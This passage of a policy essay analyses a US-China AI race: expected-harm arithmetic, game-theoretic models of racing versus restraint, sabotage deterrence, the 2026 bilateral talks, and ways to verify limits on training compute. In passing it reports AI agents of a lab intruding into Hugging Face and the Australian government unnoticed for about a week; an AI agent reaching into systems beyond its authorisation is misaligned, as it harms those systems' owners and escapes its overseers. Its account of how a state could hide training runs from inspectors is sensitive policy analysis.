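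The usual reply to Abiri is that rivals would build the same dangerous systems with fewer safeguards. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* states that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones and tend to publish their models' parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* also warns that halting development could backfire if less responsible companies or countries continued.

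This reply is strong for misuse, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, but it is weaker for accidents. Most of the serious accidents known so far happened at American companies, which have the most capable agents. Chinese laboratories will probably have similar accidents when they reach the same level, and outsiders might hear less about them. But an American laboratory doesn't prevent a Chinese accident by reaching that level first. Unless its work leads to better defences, or to safety methods that Chinese laboratories adopt, the world is exposed to both countries' accidents.

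The reply also assumes that rivals would build these systems just as soon. They would probably take longer, since they rely partly on copying American models and are short of chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to Transformer. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. If an American slowdown delayed the most dangerous Chinese models too, defenders would have more time to prepare for them.

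### Comparing the risks

Continuing makes the world safer only if it prevents more expected harm than it adds:

attack risk removed × loss from an attack > accident and misuse risk added × loss from an accident or misuse

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that continued American development lowers the chance of a devastating Chinese cyberattack from 5 per cent to 3 per cent, and that such an attack would cost $1 trillion. The expected benefit is 2 per cent of $1 trillion, or $20 billion. Suppose also that development adds a small chance of an accident or misuse that would cost $10 trillion.

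| Risk added | Expected harm added | Expected harm prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $50 billion | $20 billion | Continuing does more harm |
| 0.2 points | $20 billion | $20 billion | No difference |
| 0.1 points | $10 billion | $20 billion | Continuing prevents more harm |

The result depends on whether the added risk is one in 200 or one in 1,000. No test or historical record can distinguish between two such small chances of something that has never happened. Two careful people could therefore agree on everything else in this debate and still disagree about whether to continue development.

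The assumed losses matter just as much. If the worst accident were Amodei's botnet, and it cost $500 billion, development would have to add 4 percentage points of risk to cancel out the $20 billion benefit. The estimated harm from accidents therefore depends heavily on much larger disasters, for which there is even less evidence. The assumed loss from an attack may also be too high. NotPetya, the most expensive attack described earlier, did more than $10 billion of damage, about a hundredth of the $1 trillion assumed here. If the worst realistic Chinese attack would cost $100 billion, lowering its probability by 2 percentage points is worth only $2 billion, and even the smallest accident risk in the table outweighs that.

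The calculation should also include ordinary misuse. If better American models raised the chance of a $1 trillion attack by criminals or smaller states by 1 percentage point, they would add $10 billion of expected harm. Combined with an accident risk of 0.1 percentage points, this would cancel the whole benefit of continuing.

The company that decides how fast to develop AI would bear only part of these losses. Hugging Face and the Australian government had to deal with intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and a national blackout would cost the public far more than any AI company could pay. A company that counts only its own likely losses will therefore tend to take more risk than the public would choose. Lawsuits like California's may reduce this tendency somewhat if they succeed.

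In practice the choice is usually between developing AI faster or more slowly, so the comparison should cover only the difference between the two. Suppose a four-month slowdown gave up $5 billion of protection against China, a quarter of the total, but halved the added risk of an accident. If that risk was 0.5 points, slowing down would prevent $25 billion of expected harm and would clearly be worthwhile. If it was 0.1 points, slowing down would prevent $5 billion and break even. But if utilities needed those four months so badly that they lost all of their protection, the loss would be $20 billion, and slowing down would be a mistake at the smaller accident risk.

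## Would both sides be safer if both held back?

The United States and China would probably both be safer if both held back, but only if a race carries a serious risk of accidents and each government can trust the other to keep its word. So far they have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has promised to slow down its AI companies or to stay out of the computers that run the other's power and water.

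### When defence looks like a threat

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how a country that only wants to protect itself can still frighten its rivals. They can see its weapons but not its intentions, so they arm themselves too, and everyone ends up less safe. Jervis thought this was most dangerous when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Tanks, unlike fortresses, can be used either to defend a border or to invade another country.

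An AI model that finds software flaws, like a tank, can be used to attack or defend. Anthropic's partners use Mythos Preview to repair their own software, but Chinese officials can't rule out that American spies are using it to find ways into Chinese networks. Power stations and water plants install repairs slowly, so for years they may remain easier to attack than to defend.

Beijing used to worry mainly about immediate harms such as deepfakes and risks to children. The hacking ability of the best models has changed that, according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). A small team of programmers in California also said it had used AI to build a self-spreading program, or worm, that could have compromised millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat.

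In his September article, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, cited the abilities of American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. KPBS reports that he warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking. Anthropic says much the same about China. TechRadar's *'New arena for strategic rivalry'* reports that Chen called AI a "new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and asked for global rules.

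Some defences don't threaten rivals. A relief valve on an American water pipe is no use for attacking China, and neither is a pump that staff can run by hand. Published fixes for widely used software may even protect Chinese companies that run the same programs. A government that spent more on these defences and less on stronger hacking models would give its rivals less reason to respond.

### Two games

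Suppose each country can either race or hold back. Game theorists study such choices by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes a country prefers.

| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

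In the assurance game, each country would rather hold back if the other does too. It races only because it fears being left behind. If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, the expected values are:

holding back = 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

racing = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is better when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means that *p*, the chance that the other side holds back, must be above one half. That threshold depends on the numbers chosen. Someone who thinks that holding back alone would be a catastrophe might score that outcome −10 instead of 1, and would then need to be more than 92 per cent sure that the other side would hold back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away implies a threshold at least that high.

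Beliefs about accidents largely determine which game the two countries are in. Take the prisoner's dilemma and add a probability *q* that any race, by one country or both, ends in an accident worth 0 to everyone. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *q*), which falls below the 3 for mutual restraint once *q* exceeds 25 per cent. Above that point the countries are in an assurance game, and a country should hold back if

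*p* > (1 − *q*) / 3*q*

| Chance that a race ends in disaster | How sure a country must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | No degree of confidence is enough |
| 30% | More than 78% |
| 40% | More than 50% |
| 50% | More than 33% |

Few officials in either country would put the chance of disaster at 30 per cent. But a lower estimate might be enough, because the 25 per cent threshold assumes that racing alone brings a large benefit. If racing alone were worth only 3.2, an accident risk of just over 6 per cent would produce an assurance game. The benefit for infrastructure may well be small, since many utilities could not repair their systems in the time a lead would give them.

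A country might also do best by holding back, whatever its rival does. With the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma, this would be true if the chance of disaster were 30 per cent when one country races and more than 65 per cent when both do. Someone who favours stopping even if China never does needs to believe roughly this.

Even a prisoner's dilemma is not hopeless if the two countries face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until the other breaks the agreement, then races for good. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 in every round. Breaking it is worth 4 once and 2 in every later round. If *d* is the probability that there will be another round, keeping the agreement is better when

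3 / (1 − *d*) > 4 + 2*d* / (1 − *d*)

This is true when *d* is above one half. The threat of retaliation only works if each country can notice when the other cheats, and if the first to cheat doesn't gain such an advantage that its rival can never retaliate.

### What researchers have found about AI races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The winning team's AI is either safe or disastrous. Each team decides how carefully to work, and more care slows the team down but makes its AI more likely to be safe.

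Suppose the leading team is ahead by an amount *L*, measured so that taking every precaution would set a team back by 1. The teams' enmity, *e*, is 0 if the losing team is as happy for its rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, and 1 if it considers losing to a safe AI as bad as a disaster. If the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, the other team can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, or win by being careless enough to make up the gap, which is worth just under *s* − *L*. It will let the leader win as long as *s* is no higher than *L*/*e*, so that is the most careful the leader can be without being overtaken.

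With a lead of 0.25 and the greatest possible enmity, the AI is safe 25 per cent of the time. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises this to 50 per cent. The effect of the lead supports Anthropic's claim that a bigger lead allows more caution, while the effect of enmity suggests that better relations with China could do the same without new export controls.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when more teams join or when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a team that learns it is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This weakens the case for the two governments sharing information. But their model doesn't include agreements, and knowing how capable a rival's AI is differs from knowing whether the rival is keeping a promise.

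In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify an AI race are reasons not to race. People who want America to race often assume that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China would have a strong reason to attack before America finished building it. A system powerful enough to defeat another great power might also be too powerful for its makers to control. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust problem like the assurance game, in which each side does best by holding back if it trusts the other to do the same.

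Their argument works well against Bessent, who talks as though everything depends on who leads, but less well against someone who only wants enough of a lead to find flaws in American power stations before China does. That lead would not threaten China's survival, so China would have much less reason to start a war over it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country might also hold back because it expects its rival to sabotage its AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction.

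Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the prediction to three claims and gives his own estimate for each:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only America has superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. China will then sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
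3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows America down. Delaney is less sure of the first claim partly because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China may also expect to catch up quickly by copying or stealing American models. The second claim is doubtful because attacks on American soil could lead to nuclear war, and AI improves gradually, so there is no obvious moment to strike.

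He answers some of these doubts. China could start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate. It could also offer to limit its own AI development in return, which would make it easier for the United States to agree.

Delaney's examples of sabotage include damaging data centres' connections to the grid, missile strikes on power infrastructure and, at the extreme, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continental United States. If China ever adopted sabotage as a strategy, its hidden access to American utilities would become more valuable. A faster American AI programme could then provoke the kind of attack on infrastructure that it was meant to prevent.

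Delaney notes that people who want to make such deterrence stable might put data centres in remote places and not give them the strongest possible cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch and sabotage them without killing many people. But weaker security also makes models easier to steal, and a country can't easily leave a data centre open to Chinese sabotage while protecting it from Chinese theft.

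### How could one country show that it means no harm?

A country could also try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could make a preventive attack on itself less likely by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. It could do this without slowing its AI development, so their "restraint" is different from holding back in the two games. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

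Any government can promise restraint, so a signal of peaceful intent is convincing only if it requires a sacrifice that an aggressive government would not make. For example, a president might publicly promise never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, knowing that breaking the promise would bring embarrassment at home and abroad. Patell and Guest identify two problems. The advantage from powerful AI might far outweigh the embarrassment, so an aggressive government would make the promise and break it later. And even a sincere government may change its mind or lose an election.

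The United States could instead make aggression difficult or impossible for itself. Delaney suggests that the instructions governing a model's behaviour could forbid it to help overthrow foreign governments or to let anyone build a model without the same rule, though he doubts that America would accept such strict limits. A rule against helping to attack foreign power grids would be more relevant here. China would still have to believe that the American army had no other model without the rule.

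Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which rivals are unsure what AI can do or what America wants. China would only need to be confident enough in its safety not to attack. It might need reassurance for just a few years if it expected to catch up.

For infrastructure, the most convincing way for the United States to show restraint might be to repair flaws in industrial equipment that both countries use. Once Chinese plants installed the repairs, American hackers would permanently lose that way in. But China couldn't know how many other flaws the United States had kept secret.

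### What governments have already promised

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states use digital technology. One was that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services by hacking in breach of international law. In December the General Assembly called on all countries to be guided by the group's report, and that same month Russian hackers carried out their first attack on Ukraine's grid.

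The norm is not legally binding, and it covers damage but not hidden access. China could keep its access to American water companies for years and still claim to have respected the norm, since nothing has stopped working. A stronger norm would also forbid pre-positioning, but the United States might not want that either. President Trump's remark to Xi about doing "a lot of stuff" to China suggests that American hackers are inside Chinese networks.

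In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for its own companies. Days earlier, the New York Times had reported that their officials were also discussing a promise not to be the first to cripple the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The final agreement did not include that promise, though both governments welcomed a UN report on norms for how states should behave in cyberspace.

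The agreement on business secrets seemed to work at first. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye found that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer companies. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement can't have been the only cause. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions, while Xi was reorganising the army. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

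The episode partly supports both sides of the argument. China seems to have changed its behaviour under pressure, and private companies could see the change themselves. But the improvement didn't last, and spying on companies is a much smaller thing to give up than access to an enemy's power grid in wartime.

### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. The Americans talked mostly about misuse of AI, and the Chinese mostly about American restrictions on their industry, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision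 to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed when Donald Trump took office, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Mythos Preview helped to revive AI talks between the US and China. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue, and Bessent said he wanted a "protocol" to keep such models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

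Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents' meeting in Washington that month ended without a formal AI agreement. But both governments announced another session for November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them the "AI Dialogue".

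The incident channel could be very useful. Suppose American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Before China retaliated, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents had started, so China might learn of the intrusion before Washington did. China might also doubt the explanation, because a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident too.

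In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Xi and Trump next met, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said their countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

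Trump, who had resisted regulation, came home from his summit with Xi announcing "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human decision, but no written statement from the summit included that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

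A rule that a human must approve major attacks would do little to protect infrastructure even if both countries followed it, because a Chinese general could approve a plan to black out California and let AI carry it out. Bessent sees no conflict between the agreement and the AI race. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he still thinks a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use.

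The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the dialogue should cover pacing too. A narrower promise, not to attack each other's civilian infrastructure with AI, might be easier to reach. Geopolitechs thinks the United States may eventually seek such a promise. It would address the threat directly without requiring either country to slow down, but it would do nothing about accidents.

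### Would China hold back?

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that mutual restraint would make both sides safer. China has kept its access to American utilities despite years of complaints, and it soon broke its 2015 promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

Chinese leaders may also see less danger in AI than Amodei does. Brian Tse, who runs a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told AFP that Beijing treats AI like electricity or the car, as very useful and "ultimately manageable through regulation". If that is what Xi believes, he is in a prisoner's dilemma and his best choice is to race whatever America does, even if American leaders think they are in an assurance game. An American slowdown meant to reassure him would then only help him catch up.

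But Tse also says that recent accidents and the growing automation of AI research have made the Chinese government take the danger more seriously. Chen's article and Xi's words in Shenzhen fit this, though a government can call for human control without acting on it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that Chinese officials worry about whether America regulates its most advanced models enough. Their worry is probably sincere, because an accident at an American company could harm China too.

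Sceptics also fear that China would exploit the talks by demanding access to chips, or by continuing to train models while American companies waited. The first fear has not come true so far. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China objected, but Xi still met Trump. Talks can therefore go on alongside chip controls, but nobody at those talks is known to have asked China to slow down, and China might demand much more in return for that.

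### Would a slowdown keep China behind?

Many Chinese commentators think that is the purpose. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to KPBS. Another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who see little difference between Amodei and Trump's officials because all of them want to keep America ahead. One of the experts, Ma Jihua, predicted that "no company will actually slow down". He was wrong about Anthropic, which delayed training its next model in November.

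The wider charge is fair, since Amodei does want a large American lead and tighter export controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation could mean to Beijing if America wants China's help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power. Some Chinese observers told Geopolitechs that America seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large.

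An agreement that treats both countries equally could still favour one of them. Suppose America is seven months ahead and both countries agree to halve their speed. China would then need 14 months to reach America's present level. If they instead agreed on a ceiling, a level of AI ability that neither may exceed, China could continue developing its AI until it reached the ceiling and caught up with America. America therefore has reason to prefer a limit on speed, while China has reason to prefer a ceiling.

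China's doubts about American promises are also reasonable. Some Chinese analysts fear that Congress or the next president would abandon an agreement after China had made concessions, according to Geopolitechs, and the end of the Geneva talks suggests this could happen. They also worry that inspectors could use safety checks to spy on Chinese companies. China presents itself as a voice for developing countries, so it does not want to appear to be settling AI's future with Washington alone. In July it launched its own international AI organisation, which now has 37 members, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*.

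A ceiling on both countries' models would address the complaint that America wants to keep China behind and, if it were low enough, would also keep either country from building the most dangerous ones. But America would have to give up the lead that Bessent considers its best defence. It would have little reason to do so unless it thought the risk of an accident outweighed the protection the lead provides.

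## Could each side check that the other was holding back?

The United States and China could probably each check that the other wasn't training very large new models, though most of the tools for this would take years to develop. Neither could check that the other had no AI hacking tools. Each could search its own power and water networks for intruders, but it might find them years late or blame the wrong country.

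### Three things an agreement could limit

An agreement could limit large training runs, the possession of AI that can attack infrastructure, or the attacks themselves. Large training runs are the easiest to check. They take thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and usually months of work, and inspectors can count the chips and measure the electricity.

Possession of a model is the hardest thing to check. A trained model is a set of files that a government can copy onto a few drives, and using it takes little equipment. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened network cost $168. Inspectors could visit every large data centre in China and still miss a copy running on a few servers at an army base.

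Even if the inspectors found that copy, they would struggle to decide whether it broke the rules. Mozilla searched Firefox for flaws to repair them, and an attacker would search in much the same way. Banning the ability to find flaws would take it away from defenders too. If only hostile use were banned, inspectors would have to guess at intentions. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that cyberattacks are already so common that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools and hope somebody else would punish attackers.

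Inspection would also expose secrets. To show what its hackers could do, the United States would have to reveal the zero-days they were keeping, and China could then repair those flaws or use them itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a partial solution. The two governments could test a model inside a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both have approved, so that neither gets a copy of the other's model. But existing chips may not withstand attack by a determined government, and testing one model would not show whether a country had others.

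Attacks are easier to notice, since a town soon finds out that its pumps have stopped. Nobody has to inspect the attacker's country to detect them. Proving who was responsible is harder. By late August, American officials had still not formally blamed anyone for the July attacks on water systems, and the outages in November turned out to have ordinary causes. The best evidence may also come from spies, whom the victim will not want to expose.

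Another weakness of a ban on attacks is that the victim detects a violation only after the damage is done. A ban on pre-positioning could give earlier warning, but pre-positioning can be hard to detect. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for at least five years.

### How to check large training runs

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How intrusive? | Does it exist? |
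|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | New chips that never reach a declared data centre | Chips that disappeared before the counting began | Moderately; needs access to factories and sales records | Partly |
| Satellites and power records | Data centres using about 10 megawatts or more | Smaller or disguised ones | Little for satellites, more for power records | Yes |
| Inspections | Missing or extra chips at a declared site | Sites that nobody has declared | Very | Methods exist, but no agreement |
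| Chip-based records and network taps | False claims about what chips are doing | Undeclared chips | Very, unless the data stay sealed | Mostly designs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Small, loyal teams | Moderately | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | A company breaking its own commitments | Projects elsewhere | Very | Just beginning |

Chip accounting means recording every AI chip when it leaves the factory and tracking it to a data centre that inspectors can visit. Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Few companies make the essential parts. ASML alone makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need.

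Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the AI chip supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. But China makes some AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think further work could reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. Even if only 1 per cent of all chips stayed missing, those roughly 200,000 chips would be enough for two very large secret data centres.

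Satellite images could help to find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a data centre's size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. One with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts of power, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. In one test, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

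Nobody in that test was trying to hide, but a government could disguise its chips by putting them in a smelter or cryptocurrency mine, since these also use a lot of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a disguised site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think 100,000 would be hard to hide.

At declared data centres, inspectors could begin almost immediately by counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. It would be harder to tell what the chips were doing. The operator could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a random sample on computers that both countries trusted and check that the results matched. The log would have to account for nearly all of the chips' working time. In a data centre with 50,000 chips, a log that covered 97 per cent of that time would leave unexplained computing equal to the full-time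 work of 1,500 chips.

A cruder method needs no access to the company's code. Engineers could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and limit how much data passes between groups. The chips could still send text to customers, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart find this method especially promising because it requires only minor changes to existing technology.

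*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several devices that could make the records more trustworthy. Chips could log their own work, taps could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could check a data centre's power use against its declared jobs. The chips' own logs would be the most precise, but both governments would have to trust whoever made the chips. Taps and sensors avoid part of that problem, and engineers could fit some versions to existing machines.

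Most of these devices do not exist yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap for this purpose, but only in outline. The tap would also record nothing about chips that a government had never declared.

People who work on a secret project can reveal it even if it leaves no trace outside the building. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people do research relevant to frontier AI, few enough for officials to interview many of them. He suggests rewarding informants, as the United States does for reports of financial fraud. The American scheme gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer might care more about asylum for their family than about money.

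Larger secret projects are much more likely to be exposed by whistleblowers. If each member had a 0.2 per cent chance of informing on the project in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 people would have a 63 per cent chance of exposure each year, and one with 50 people would have about a 10 per cent chance. If AI agents take over most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and whistleblowers will be less useful for detecting it.

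Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. America's nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every power plant it oversees since 1978. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei thinks evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. METR has already had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems.

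AI Futures Project thinks such auditors, backed by the government, would be enough to enforce an American slowdown but not an agreement with China. A government can tamper with hardware in ways that a company probably wouldn't, and it can run a secret project at a site the auditors never visit. Neither country is likely to welcome the other's evaluators. Anthropic, for example, accuses Chinese companies of copying its models and is very unlikely to give a Chinese evaluator the access an employee has.

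Scher and Thiergart judge that most methods of checking an agreement need years of research, though physical inspections could often substitute for the missing technology. If the two governments signed an agreement without preparing for it, AI Futures Project warns, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while. It is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a chip is off than to confirm what it is doing, so a complete pause is easier to check than pacing, though it means giving up far more. The plans for the US–China dialogue that The Straits Times reported in November mentioned no limits, but the Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare ways of checking an agreement.

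### How good do the checks have to be?

Take the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 1 for holding back alone. Suppose that one country cheats, and that the other has a probability *d* of discovering this before the cheating pays off. If it does, both race and the cheat gets 2. Otherwise the cheat gets 4. Cheating is therefore worth

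2*d* + 4(1 − *d*) = 4 − 2*d*

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating stops paying once *d* exceeds one half.

That threshold rises with how much a country expects to gain by racing alone. If the prize were worth 10 instead of 4, *d* would have to exceed 87.5 per cent. If it were worth 3.2, about 17 per cent would be enough. Fairly poor checks are therefore enough for governments that expect a modest advantage from AI, but those that believe it will decide everything need nearly perfect ones.

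The discovery also has to come in time. Breakout time is how long a country that breaks the agreement needs to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors have the same chance *m* of discovering the cheat each month, and breakout takes *B* months, then

*d* = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*B*

For *d* to reach one half, the inspectors need a 21 per cent chance of detecting the breakout each month if it takes three months, but a 6 per cent chance if it takes 12. The other country also needs time to respond. If it spent three months arguing about the evidence, a 12-month breakout would leave nine months for detection, and the inspectors would need a 7 per cent chance each month.

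A bigger hidden data centre shortens breakout time but is easier to find. The next table shows how long training would take, on the rough assumption that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations.

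| Hidden H100s | Power | Time for 10²⁷ calculations | Time for 10²⁵ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | About 800 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | About 80 years | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 9.5 months | 3 days |

If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ calculations, a side that cheated would need nearly 100,000 hidden chips to finish within a year. Inspectors would need about a 7 per cent chance of finding that site each month, which seems achievable. If 10²⁵ calculations are enough, a site with 1,000 chips could finish just as quickly, and it might look like a hotel from above.

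Using several checks can raise *d*. If three independent checks each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 per cent. Baker and colleagues recommend up to six such layers for this reason. But a government careful enough to disguise its data centre has probably also chosen loyal staff, so if one check fails, the others may well fail too.

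### What could defeat the checks?

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it fell tenfold each year, near the high end of the estimates given earlier, a cheat who needed 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years. If it fell threefold each year, the same drop would take about four years. Any agreement that limits only compute will become harder to enforce every year.

Governments could try to slow this by also restricting research. But Scher cites a study of the methods used in two leading 2024 models, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100s. He calls an experiment of that size "effectively undetectable". Larger experiments would be easier to find, and researchers usually need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

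A legal ban could greatly slow work on frontier AI even if some people evaded it. Scher guesses that it would cut this work to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, since most companies and investors obey the law. If progress fell in proportion, to a tenth of its former rate, the hundredfold drop in compute would take 20 years instead of two. But his figure is speculative, and a government running a secret project would ignore the ban.

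Models also improve after their initial training, largely through reinforcement learning, and generating a model's practice attempts can look just like serving customers. Restricting data flow between groups of chips would not stop a company from collecting the successful attempts as text and training another model on them. AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. That would help only if auditors could see where the training data came from.

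For infrastructure, the most serious gap in verification is that governments can adapt existing models for attack. The strictest proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would allow up to 10²³ calculations of further training on an existing model. A hundred H100s in a container could do this in about a month, and neither satellites nor power records would reveal them. Better supporting software can also make a model more dangerous without further training. An agreement would leave every government with the models it already had, including any stolen ones.

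A country could also cheat openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, acknowledges that its methods for detecting secret breaches would not prevent open ones. Its first response would be diplomacy and economic sanctions. If China had a million idle chips, though, it could complete a run of 10²⁷ calculations in about a month, probably before sanctions had much effect. AI Futures Project has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both countries would lose chips if the agreement collapsed.

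### What arms treaties suggest

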